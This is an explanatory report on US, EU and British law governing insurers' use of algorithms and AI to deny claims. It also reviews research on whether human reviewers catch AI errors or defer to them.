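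Illinois and Indiana passed laws on downcoding, which rules that cover only denials don't address. Cigna reportedly resumed the practice for some physicians' bills. Starting in 2028, software in Illinois may flag a bill as too high, but a person must make or review every decision to downcode it. Insurers there also may not downcode a bill solely because of its diagnosis codes.

### Medicare's rules on algorithms

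A federal regulation in force since January 2024 allows Medicare Advantage plans to use algorithms but requires them to base medical-necessity decisions on "the circumstances of each specific individual." A physician or another professional with suitable expertise must review each denial. CMS added in guidance issued on February 6, 2024, that an algorithm cannot be the sole basis for a decision.

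If a tool forecasts 17 days of nursing care for the hip patient, a plan therefore can't stop paying on day 17 just because the forecast has run out. It needs evidence that this patient has recovered enough. But CMS did not define an adequate review or explain how it would check one. Schwarcz argues that even the 1.2 seconds per claim reported at Cigna might technically satisfy the guidance. Such a review may satisfy the ban on relying solely on an algorithm, but it is harder to reconcile with the regulation, because a reviewer who sees only two billing codes knows very little about the individual.

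In late 2024, CMS also proposed requiring plans to provide services equitably whether a person or an automated system was involved. The final rule of April 2025 left out this requirement. KLRD reports that CMS noted broad interest in the subject and said it would continue to consider future rules. The existing rule on individual circumstances stayed in place.

Medicaid's federal rules are less specific and do not explicitly address AI. They require private plans that run Medicaid coverage to have "an individual" with appropriate expertise make any decision to deny services, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026).

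### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

By late July 2026, federal efforts to override state AI laws had not stopped any of these insurance statutes. In 2025, congressional Republicans tried and failed to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws considered too burdensome and told the Commerce Department to evaluate such laws by March 11, 2026. Manatt Health found in July that the Commerce Department had not published its evaluation.

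The Justice Department has acted once, by joining a lawsuit that the AI company xAI brought against Colorado's general law on AI discrimination. A court blocked enforcement in April 2026, and Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one in May. The dispute did not concern Colorado's separate law on insurers' reviews.

The White House has also asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws while preserving general state laws against fraud and consumer harm. A bipartisan draft bill released in June would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but it expressly exempts laws on the use of AI. Insurance statutes regulate use, so they would survive this bill, but a broader override could threaten them. Arizona's law would be among the hardest to attack as an AI regulation because it does not mention AI.

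### Employer plans beyond the reach of state law

The largest gap in the state laws is for self-funded plans, in which an employer pays its workers' medical costs itself and hires a company such as UnitedHealthcare or Cigna to process claims. In an insured plan, the employer buys coverage and the insurer pays those costs. The federal Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) exempts self-funded private plans from most state insurance law, and KFF expects it to override state AI rules on claims too.

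Two hip patients in California could therefore carry cards from the same insurer and have different rights. A physician must consider the patient's history before denying care under an insured plan, but a patient in a self-funded plan probably can't rely on that rule. Most workers with employer coverage are in self-funded plans.

ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of every claim, but the Labor Department has not explained what that means when software takes part. Many insurers pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review clinical denials of prior authorization. For someone in a self-funded plan, that voluntary promise may be more specific than any law on AI, though an insurer can more easily back out of it.

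### Property and car insurance

The new state laws on AI denials mostly cover health insurance. Florida legislators considered requiring human review of claim denials in other kinds of insurance too, but the bill failed. A homeowner with a damaged roof generally has to rely on older rules that apply no matter how an insurer handles claims. For example, the state regulators' association, NAIC, has a model law on claims practices that prohibits insurers from refusing to pay "without conducting a reasonable investigation."

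In December 2023, the association adopted a model bulletin explaining that existing insurance law applies to decisions made or supported by AI. By April 2026, 25 states had issued guidance based on it. The bulletin covers all kinds of state-regulated insurance and applies to work such as claims and fraud detection. Regulators expect each insurer to have written policies on AI, test its systems, supervise outside vendors and provide records on request. But the bulletin does not require that a person make the decision to deny a claim. An insurer could follow it and still let software refuse the roof claim, as long as the refusal met the ordinary rules.

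Colorado's regulation is more demanding. It requires insurers to manage the risks of their algorithms, including bias, which is a different protection from having a person review each refusal. The regulation originally applied to life insurers, but the state extended it to car and health insurers in October 2025. Those insurers had to comply fully by July 2026 and must report on their compliance every year.

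### Whether a denial without real review is bad faith

Schwarcz wants courts to close part of this gap through bad-faith law, which lets customers seek more than the unpaid claim when an insurer treats them unreasonably. Without these extra damages, an insurer can profit by refusing valid claims. Suppose it wrongly refuses 100 roof claims of $4,800 each, and ten homeowners sue and win. If the court orders it to pay only those ten claims, the insurer pays $48,000 and keeps $432,000, before legal costs. Extra damages of $43,200 in each successful case would cancel that gain.

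Courts usually ask whether the denial was wrong and whether the insurer had a reasonable basis for it. Many also require proof that the insurer knew it had no reasonable basis or recklessly ignored that possibility. A poor investigation can support the customer's case, but in almost every state the customer must also show that the denial was wrong. In Washington, one of the few exceptions, the highest court allowed a customer to sue over a bad-faith investigation even if the policy did not cover the loss.

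Schwarcz argues that a denial without meaningful human review causes an injury separate from the denial itself. Research on courts, workplaces and policing has found that people care whether a decision-maker listens to them, treats them with respect and seems impartial, even when they lose. A homeowner who uploads photographs to software supplies information without anyone listening. The harm may be greater because people usually make claims after something has gone badly wrong.

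Schwarcz wants courts to treat heavily automated denials as "powerful evidence" of bad faith, though he does not propose that every automated denial automatically count as bad faith. Some states could let customers sue even when the denial was correct, while others could treat the lack of review as initial evidence that the insurer was reckless.

Suppose an employee spends two seconds on the homeowner's claim and refuses it because the AI has found an exclusion for wear. If the refusal is wrong because of the page that extends coverage to older roofs, the two-second review would help prove recklessness. If the exclusion applies, the homeowner would lose in most states today but could still have a legal claim under the broadest version of Schwarcz's proposal.

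One objection Schwarcz considers is that the market might solve the problem, because customers who dislike automated denials could choose another insurer. He answers that buyers know little about claims practices, which is persuasive given how vague most insurers' promises are. He also notes that no insurer seems to advertise cheaper coverage in exchange for automated denials. That is weaker evidence, because a company would be unlikely to advertise how it refuses claims even if some customers would accept the trade.

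Cost and accuracy are more serious problems. Mandatory review could raise premiums, and software may be better than people at some coverage questions. People working with AI often perform worse than the AI alone because they reject correct answers. Schwarcz accepts these drawbacks in return for fairer treatment and greater trust. He also hopes the law would encourage insurers to automate payments and leave refusals to people, as Lemonade reportedly does. The company said software alone handled about 55% of its claim approvals by the end of 2025.

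The proposal would also make class actions easier, because everyone whose claim went through the same system would share the question of whether reviewers had time to disagree with the software. A dispute over whether a roof was worn out depends on the particular roof. Class actions could expose insurers to very large judgments and push them to settle even when their reviews were fair, but they would also help customers whose losses are too small to justify suing alone.

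Courts would still have to distinguish a real review from a quick signature. Schwarcz admits that every practical test has a flaw. For example, reviewers could wait out a minimum review time before clicking, or open a file as required without reading it. But he argues that courts could at least condemn the extreme cases and develop clearer rules over time.

The proposal works best when the denial was wrong, because a rushed review is then good evidence that the insurer did not care whether the denial was correct. The case for damages after a correct denial is weaker, because the research Schwarcz cites does not establish how much harm a correct but automated insurance denial causes. The change also would not help people in employer plans governed by ERISA, who can recover the benefits owed to them but not damages for how the insurer handled the claim. More than 150 million Americans get health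 coverage through such plans.

### Inspections and records

States have given regulators wide powers to inspect insurers' software, but most require few records about individual reviews.

| State | Who may inspect | What insurers must record or disclose |
|---|---|---|
| California | State health regulators, through audits and periodic on-site surveys | Written policies on AI; the responsible clinician's name and telephone number when they notify the treating physician of a denial |
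| Texas | The insurance commissioner, at any time | No record of AI use required by SB 815 |
| Nebraska | The insurance department or an outside auditor, at any time | Public notice if they use AI in reviews |
| Maryland | The insurance commissioner | Quarterly reports on whether software was used in making adverse decisions |
| Arizona | No inspection power in HB 2175 | Which medical director was responsible for a prior authorization denial |
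| Washington | The insurance commissioner, who may audit policies and procedures for AI | The percentage of denials that AI aided; the reviewer's credentials in denial notices |

California has the strongest penalties in this group. Its managed care regulator can fine a health plan for each violation of the law, and a willful violation is a crime. The regulator must also discuss compliance in its survey reports, which could eventually give outsiders some evidence of whether plans comply.

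Arizona no longer requires a medical director to sign a written denial of prior authorization, but the insurer must keep an internal record of who was responsible, according to ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules*. The loss is small because a signature proves little about the quality of a review. A regulator could not tell from either the signature or the internal record whether the director had opened the file.

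Maryland's reports may produce the first useful statewide counts of AI-assisted denials. The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Updates to Carrier Reporting Form for Adverse Decisions and Grievances* (2025) requires insurers to report whether AI, an algorithm or other software was used "in making the adverse decision." Two insurers with the same process could answer differently, one saying no because a physician made the decision and the other saying yes because software summarized the record. Washington's question about denials "aided by" AI is better because it doesn't imply that the software decided. Both states would need to define these phrases clearly before anyone could compare companies.

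Twelve states, including Maryland, are also testing the NAIC's AI evaluation tool. Examiners use it to review an insurer's AI systems and the insurer's controls over them, though under the November draft they could skip a rule-based system like PxDx.

### Few public penalties

No state appears to have announced a fine, order or audit finding for a violation of its AI-denial law. In the closest federal case, the Labor Department relied on older rules to accuse a large administrator of employer health plans of automatically denying claims in bulk, without evaluating medical necessity in each case. The settlement created a fund to compensate patients, KFF reports. The allegations did not necessarily involve AI, but the case shows that regulators can act against automated denials without a new AI law.

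CMS took public action against Virtix, WISeR's contractor in Washington, but the action was over late answers. Deadlines are easier to enforce than rules about judgment, because a patient can prove a missed deadline with two dates but has no similar way to prove that a physician barely looked at the file. Nebraska makes enforcement especially simple by treating a request as approved if the reviewer misses a legal deadline.

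Penalties are lacking partly because some of the laws are new. Arizona's took effect only in the summer of 2026, and some others are not yet in force. But violations would be hard to find even under older laws. Patients receive a letter giving medical reasons for the denial, and in many states insurers don't have to say in the letter that software recommended it. Texas dropped a proposal to make insurers tell patients whether and how they had used AI. Nebraska requires insurers to give a general notice that they use AI, but patients can't tell from it whether AI affected a particular denial.

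Appeals don't necessarily reveal a violation either. In Maryland, insurers reversed 49.9% of the adverse decisions that people challenged through the state's grievance process in 2024, according to MHA (2026), the state's hospital association. The figure doesn't show why, and the association wants future reports to specify whether insurers received new information or reconsidered the same evidence.

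An earlier bill in the Minnesota Legislature would have given patients a more direct remedy. It would have required the physician reviewing a case to attest in writing that AI was not used, and would have voided any denial that broke this rule. A patient would have had to prove only that the insurer had used AI, not that the care was necessary. But the bill would have discouraged harmless uses, such as finding a page in a long record. According to Manatt Health, the law Minnesota passed in 2026 instead bars denials by AI alone and requires disclosure.

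State attorneys general could also use general consumer-protection laws, which prohibit deceptive business practices in all 50 states. If an insurer publicly promised that AI never denies claims but let software issue denials, the false promise might be illegal. Some states also let customers sue over such practices. The wording of the promise would matter, because a promise about "AI" might not cover software that applies a fixed rule.

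Regulators may already be able to get better evidence than they have published. Cigna's monthly scorecards recorded how many PxDx cases each physician handled, so at least one insurer had data that could reveal impossibly fast reviews. Texas and Nebraska can inspect automated review systems at any time. Their examiners could select denials at random and ask when the reviewer received each file, which documents they opened and when they decided. A decision made four seconds after receiving the file, with no documents opened, would be strong evidence in Arizona or California, but under Nebraska's AI clause the insurer could still argue that the physician's agreement was enough.

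## European and British law: when a recommendation counts as a decision

An insurer could not rely on an employee's four-second agreement as easily in the European Union as in Nebraska. The EU's highest court has held that a computer-generated score can itself count as the decision, even when another organization gives the customer the final answer. That case was about a loan, and no court appears to have applied the ruling to an insurance claim, but the court was interpreting a general rule on automated decisions that also covers insurers.

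### The right not to be subject to an automated decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing to pay the homeowner's $4,800 repair bill would probably have such an effect, since the homeowner has a contract with the insurer. Article 22 doesn't mention AI, so an insurer could not avoid it just by calling its software a simple sorting tool, as Cigna does with PxDx.

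The law allows automated decisions in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorizes it and protects the person's rights.
- The person has explicitly consented.

A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A private health insurer would also need the patient's explicit consent to use their health data, or a law that permits its use for reasons of substantial public interest.

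Article 22 is therefore looser than an approve-only rule in one respect. If an exception applies, software can refuse a claim, and a person has to review it only if the customer objects. An insurer would most likely rely on the contract exception, but it would have to explain why an automated refusal was necessary. That would be difficult if its competitors had employees decide similar claims within a day, as Allianz says it does for spoiled-food claims in Australia.

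The article also does not distinguish between approvals and refusals. Read literally, it could cover the pet insurance claims that Allianz's software pays in Germany with no employee involved, though a customer paid in full has little reason to complain.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in court as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

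The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating a score could already be an automated decision. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, answered by checking three conditions:

1. **There must be a decision.** The court read the word broadly enough to include the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness.
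2. **Automated processing alone must produce it.** SCHUFA's scoring clearly met this condition, because software calculated the score from personal data.
3. **It must have a legal or similarly significant effect.** The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases."

Producing a score therefore counts as an automated decision if the organization that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

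The court also worried about a gap in the law. People subject to an automated decision are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved." If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions even if nobody invokes it, so SCHUFA needed one of the exceptions. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the German law on scoring provided one.

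In February 2025 the same court ruled on how far the right to information extends when a company claims trade secrets, in a case involving another credit company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Clyde & Co's *ECJ Ruling on Automated Decision-Making and Data Subject Access* (2025) notes that the ruling matters to insurers as they adopt AI. A customer who cannot learn why the software proposed a refusal will find it hard to contest the refusal.

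### An insurer whose staff nearly always agree

Suppose a European insurer receives 1,000 storm claims. Its software recommends paying 900 and refusing 100, and employees make the final decisions. They pay all 900 and refuse 98 of the 100. A homeowner whose claim was among the 98 argues that the software made the decision.

The SCHUFA judgment supports the homeowner because the court read "decision" broadly, looked at what happened in practice, and refused to treat the score as a mere preparatory step. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the scores counted as automated decisions even if people at the banks were involved, because those people followed the scores in almost every case. If a signature were enough to avoid Article 22, an insurer could automate its refusals and keep one employee to sign them.

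The homeowner would, however, need to show how often employees accept the software's proposed refusals, because the finding in the SCHUFA case was about low scores that led to refusals. That share is 98% in the homeowner's case. If the employees had refused only 60 of the 100 claims and paid the other 40, the share would be 60%, which would be much weaker evidence that the software decides, even though they would still have agreed with it on 960 of all 1,000 claims, or 96%.

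The insurer's best reply is that the SCHUFA case involved two organizations. An insurer that runs its own software knows how it works and can explain the result, which narrows the gap that worried the court but does not close it. These rules require the insurer to explain the software's logic to the homeowner only if the decision was automated, so under a narrow reading it could have the information and still withhold it.

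Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the judgment also depended on a factual finding about how banks used the scores. As with Allianz's dashboards, a very high rate of agreement can mean either that the software is accurate or that employees accept whatever it proposes. A court that looked only at that rate could penalize an insurer for having accurate software.

It is more reasonable to treat a very high rate of agreement as evidence that the software decides, and let the insurer rebut it by showing what its employees read and when they disagreed. The British data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), took a similar position in 2019, when British law still contained Article 22. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) quotes the ICO's view that decisions may effectively be solely automated if reviewers routinely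 agree with an AI system and "cannot demonstrate they have genuinely assessed" its outputs. Physicians who signed batches of denials, as Cigna's did, would have trouble demonstrating this.

The argument for applying the SCHUFA judgment is strongest when an outside company scores claims for an insurer, because the arrangement is structured the same way. RPC's *CJEU rules on what constitutes "automated decision-making" under the GDPR* warns that suppliers of such calculations may have to comply with Article 22 even if they do not make the final decision. The judgment is harder to apply to a fraud rating like the one Zurich's claims handlers see, because a high rating may lead to an investigation rather than a refusal. The customer would have to show that the rating usually determined the outcome or that the delay itself was serious enough for Article 22 to apply.

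### The EU AI Act leaves out most claims software

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates AI according to its purpose. Its strictest rules apply to systems it classifies as "high-risk," which must meet standards including accuracy and human oversight. In insurance, that category covers only software that assesses risk or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance, not car or home insurance.

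The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, does not classify the management of health insurance claims as high-risk. The Commission reasons that checking whether a claim is valid, or calculating how much to pay, is different from assessing risk or setting a price. It acknowledges that the result might affect a customer's "enjoyment of the health insurance." The draft is a fair reading of the words "risk assessment and pricing," but a patient can lose more from a refused claim than from a higher premium.

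The draft treats public benefits much more strictly. Software is high-risk if a public authority uses it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, including healthcare, even if the software only influences the official's decision.

| What the software does | Status in the draft |
|---|---|
| Assesses an applicant for health insurance | High-risk |
| Checks a claim on a private health policy | Not high-risk |
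| Checks a claim for a damaged roof | Not high-risk |
| Flags applications for public sickness benefits for a fraud check by an official | High-risk |
| Decides which applications for public healthcare need a closer examination | High-risk, even if an official forwards them |
| Summarizes medical reports for an official who must also review the relevant information | Exempt |

The Commission in effect accepts the routing objection for public healthcare applications. It considers the software's first assessment a "decisive step," although a person forwards the file and someone else examines it. Two hip patients could therefore have different protection depending on who covers them. If a public health fund counts as a public authority, its software for screening rehabilitation requests would be high-risk, while a private insurer could use the same software for claims without the duties that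 apply to high-risk systems.

A company also can't take a system out of the high-risk category just by requiring a person to approve its output. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the software's task is narrow or preparatory. Under Article 22, by contrast, genuine human involvement takes a decision outside the rule. The draft also treats several AI agents working together toward a high-risk purpose as one system, so a company could not avoid the duties by dividing the job among them.

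None of these duties apply yet. The EU postponed their start from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amending law took effect on July 27, six days before the original start date, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Systems already in use when the duties start will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly. The position on claims could still change, because the Commission planned to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026).

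#### The insurance regulator's opinion

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates national insurance supervisors, has tried to cover the rest of the industry's AI through existing insurance law. Its *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025) sets out what supervisors should expect from insurers, in proportion to each system's risk. According to DLA Piper (2025), the main subjects include fairness, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy and human oversight, and insurers must define who is responsible for what.

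During the consultation, the Actuarial Association of Europe (2025) said that AI may pose significant risks outside life and health underwriting, including in automated claims handling. Insurers worried that the opinion might add requirements. The draft said it set out no new ones, but the trade association Insurance Europe questioned whether the rest of the text was consistent with that. Both concerns are reasonable. A supervisor can use the opinion to ask how an insurer's employees oversee its claims software, but the homeowner can't use it to demand a human decision.

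### Britain's test of meaningful human involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* keeps the phrase "based solely on automated processing" and defines it to cover decisions with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision." To judge whether involvement was meaningful, a company must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. A forecast of the hip patient's recovery is profiling, so a reviewer who relied on it would have to do more to show meaningful involvement than one who used software to find a page in the record.

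The new rules took effect on February 5, 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026). *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards." A British insurer may let software refuse the roof claim without first showing that automation was necessary, but it must tell the homeowner about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

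Health claims remain more restricted. Software may refuse a health claim on its own only if the patient has explicitly consented, or if the decision meets a public-interest condition and is either necessary for a contract or has a basis in law. One of those conditions covers insurance, so a health insurer may be able to automate refusals. But under the draft guidance in the ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026), a company relying on a contract must have no reasonable, less intrusive way to achieve the same purpose. An insurer that already sends its refusals to clinicians would find that hard to argue.

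#### What the regulator expects of a reviewer

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), also a draft, gives a more detailed standard than most American laws. For human involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when the review can still change it;
- have the authority and discretion to alter it;
- understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
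- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should do this for every decision, and the company should record how. Checking only a sample isn't enough, because some customers' cases would go unchecked. Designing the software doesn't count as involvement either. The guidance lists the denial of insurance among the effects that can make a decision significant. A physician who agreed to the hip patient's denial after four seconds without opening the record would fail the test for involvement, whatever their formal authority.

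The guidance is weaker on fixed rules. Under it, software does not make a decision if it only applies a simple rule that a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. An insurer could argue that a list matching tests to diagnoses, like Cigna's, is such a rule. The comparison is poor because applying the list means using a patient's health information to determine whether a test was necessary. The final guidance should make this clear.

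The regulator also distinguishes human involvement, which comes before a decision takes effect, from human intervention, which comes after a customer asks for it. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) requires a company to act on such a request within one month, or three if the case is complex. That wait may be acceptable for a roof repair, but a review next month would do little to help the hip patient if they need nursing care this week.

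The table applies both sets of rules to a refusal. The third row is a prediction, because no court appears to have decided such a case about an insurance claim.

| Who refuses the claim | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone, for a roof | Illegal unless an exception applies | Legal with safeguards |
| Software alone, using health data | Illegal without explicit consent or a public-interest law | Illegal without explicit consent or a public-interest condition |
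| An employee who agrees after four seconds | Probably the same as software alone | Probably the same as software alone |
| An employee who studies the file and is free to disagree | Probably outside Article 22 | Outside the rules on automated decisions |

The British standard may still change. The ICO's guidance was still a draft in August 2026, when Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) described the code that the regulator must now write. Courts will have to take the finished code into account. With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations that define what counts as meaningful involvement, which could make the test stricter or looser. The SCHUFA judgment does not bind British courts, though RPC expected it to influence them. It may have less influence now that Parliament has replaced the article it interpreted.

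### No known insurance case

No court or regulator in the EU or Britain appears to have publicly ruled that an insurer's refusal of a claim was an unlawful automated decision. The British rules apply only to decisions made since February 2026, so there has been little time for rulings under them.

Companies' descriptions of their software may also keep cases from arising. According to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), an assessment of the draft's likely effects, many organizations classify their systems as "decision support" because a person has some part in the process. It cites a 2024 survey in which 55% of the AI applications at British financial firms involved automated decision-making, but only 2% of the automated uses were fully autonomous. For the other 98%, the legal position depends on what the people involved actually do. OQ could rely on a court's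 finding that banks nearly always followed a low score, but a homeowner would first have to get the insurer's records of how often its employees reject a proposed refusal.

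## Whether human reviewers correct the machine, and how to test it

Most of these laws and promises rely on a person to stop a wrong denial. But people sometimes accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. Researchers have measured it among physicians, pathologists and benefits caseworkers, though apparently not among insurance reviewers deciding real requests.

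### How often people follow wrong advice

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with the sources it cited and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. In 17 of those 48 (35%), the physician abandoned the right answer.

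Some studies report much lower rates, partly because they count all readings, including those in which the AI was right. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with AI. Wrong advice turned a correct estimate into a wrong one in about 7% of all AI-assisted estimates. In a randomized trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted the AI's mistake in only 12 of 5,264 readings, or 0.2%. However, the AI was wrong only 120 times, so they adopted about one in ten of its mistakes. An insurer could truthfully publish either figure from the trial, but the one-in-ten rate is more useful to a patient whose file contains a wrong recommendation.

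In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers who help people apply for food stamps a 45-question test on the program's rules. Most saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers had deliberately made some suggestions wrong. On easy questions, caseworkers without a chatbot were right 75% of the time, while those who saw a wrong suggestion were right about 30% of the time. That comparison included only four easy questions, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

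The caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy also had almost no relation to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They said they followed it about 70% of the time. How often they agreed with it depended mostly on the caseworker and hardly at all on whether the chatbot was accurate.

Training does not solve the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases. Those offered sound advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9%, while those offered advice with planted errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%. If the second group matched the first on the three cases with sound advice, it scored about 23 points lower on the other three. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician about 70% of the physicians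 did so. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

### Time limits, explanations and deciding first

Rosbach's experts worked under a time limit on half of the images. On those images they relied more on the AI, and when it misled them their answers were further from the truth, though they didn't abandon correct estimates more often. An insurance reviewer misled by an AI might similarly approve five days of nursing care when hurried, but ten with more time. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

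Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on second opinions from language models, summarizes two earlier studies. In one, pictures meant to explain the AI's reasoning did not remove the harm from biased advice. In the other, written explanations that contained errors made physicians agree more often with a diagnosis.

The physicians in Chanda's experiment judged whether each cited source supported the software's answer. When their own answer was right and the software's was wrong, they kept theirs in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the software, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. Some may have rated a source as supportive because the answer had already persuaded them, so the citations might not have caused the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that when an agent must cite a policy clause for each recommendation,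 as in the storm-damaged roof example, a real clause that doesn't settle the claim could make a wrong refusal harder to catch.

A warning about the particular case seems to work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT's help, again with planted errors in three. Half also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. An insurer could show its reviewers a red light on a doubtful denial, although a mistaken green light would presumably make them less careful.

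People often suggest that reviewers should decide before they see the software's answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested this with 70 American clinicians and written cases. Clinicians scored 75% without AI, 82% when they answered first and 85% when the AI answered first. The difference between the two orders could have been due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the clinicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher.

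This result doesn't settle which order insurers should use. The AI alone averaged 87%, so deferring to it usually helped, and the trial provides little evidence of how well each order protects against bad advice. Another advantage of answering first is that it leaves a record of what the reviewer thought before the software could influence them. In the trial, this record showed that clinicians' scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's answer and fell in 12. An insurer with the same record could count how many approvals turned into denials.

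The software should also produce its answer before it has access to the reviewer's. When clinicians in Everett's study went first, the AI had access to their answers, and in 48% of a sample of those cases its output included all three of the clinician's diagnoses. When the AI went first, this happened in 3%. Software that is given a reviewer's notes before making a recommendation may just repeat the reviewer's opinion.

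### Wrongly overruling good advice

Reviewers also reject correct advice. In Gosciak's experiment, caseworkers answered 49% of questions correctly without a chatbot and 76% with one that was 96% to 100% accurate. They would have done better still by following every suggestion. Chanda's software was right on about 87% of the questions that three physicians rated. With its help, the physicians were right 83% of the time, probably slightly worse than the software would have done alone.

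Human involvement doesn't always reduce accuracy. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports a field experiment at a European savings bank in which giving a banker the final say over AI investment advice did not lower its quality. Customers were also more likely to follow the advice when a banker was involved. Patients may likewise be more willing to accept a denial that a physician has signed, which is a problem if the physician added nothing to the decision.

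However, overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether reviewers protect patients. Suppose software recommends 100 denials, 10 of them wrong. A reviewer reverses 5 of the wrong denials but also approves 10 requests that the insurer should have refused. Total mistakes rise from 10 to 15, but wrong denials fall from 10 to 5. Since a wrong denial usually does more harm than a wrong approval, the reviewer may well be worth having.

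### How far the results apply to insurers

None of these participants had an employer that saved money when they followed bad advice. They also had more time than Cigna's reviewers. Everett's clinicians spent over ten minutes on each case, while Cigna's batch denials reportedly took an average of 1.2 seconds each. The planted errors in these experiments also did not consistently favor anyone. Under an approve-only rule, however, reviewers see only the requests that the software has not approved, so its mistakes in those files are likely to favor denial.

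A trial with staff who decide unemployment claims in Colorado suggests that people also behave differently when researchers are watching. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) had eight adjudicators draft follow-up questions for 200 past claims, using an AI tool in alternate weeks. Six quality reviewers then compared the drafts without knowing who or what had written them. The tool made no clear difference to quality, although all eight adjudicators called it useful. It saved an average of four seconds per draft, which could easily be chance.

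The quality reviewers preferred the drafts adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial to those the agency had originally sent, by 56% to 26%. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the adjudicators may have been unusually skilled, had no backlog to clear, or took more care because they were in a study. Any of these would make human review look better in a trial than it is on an ordinary day. An insurer's own demonstration, with selected reviewers and no quota, would have the same problem.

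Insurance reviewers have some advantages. Many see the same few procedures every day, and in Rosbach's study, more experienced participants relied less on the AI. Some reviewers may also be suspicious of the software. TechSpot reports that when claims adjusters mentioned AI in reviews on the job site Glassdoor, 98% of those reviews were negative, and that many adjusters say they have to fix its mistakes. But a reviewer who distrusts the software may not feel free to overrule it. One review quoted by Taylor (2026), in *You Know Who Really Hates AI?*, complained that the employer was "asking humans not to use their thoughts and brains." People who post reviews are not a fair sample of adjusters, so this is evidence that some face such pressure, but it doesn't show that the pressure is common.

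A rushed reviewer at an insurer probably catches fewer wrong denials than the people in these experiments would, but nobody has published the data needed to check.

### What the Stanford researchers found and proposed

Michelle Mello and three Stanford colleagues reviewed insurers' use of AI in a *Health Affairs* article in January 2026 and a policy brief the next month. The brief, *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026), reports that many insurers do not document their models' accuracy or test for bias, and that a significant share make nobody accountable for the tools. It bases the finding about accountability on the state regulators' survey and gives no percentage. The team itself assessed tools at Stanford's hospitals, where it found that some staff who prepare coverage requests knew little about the weaknesses of generative AI.

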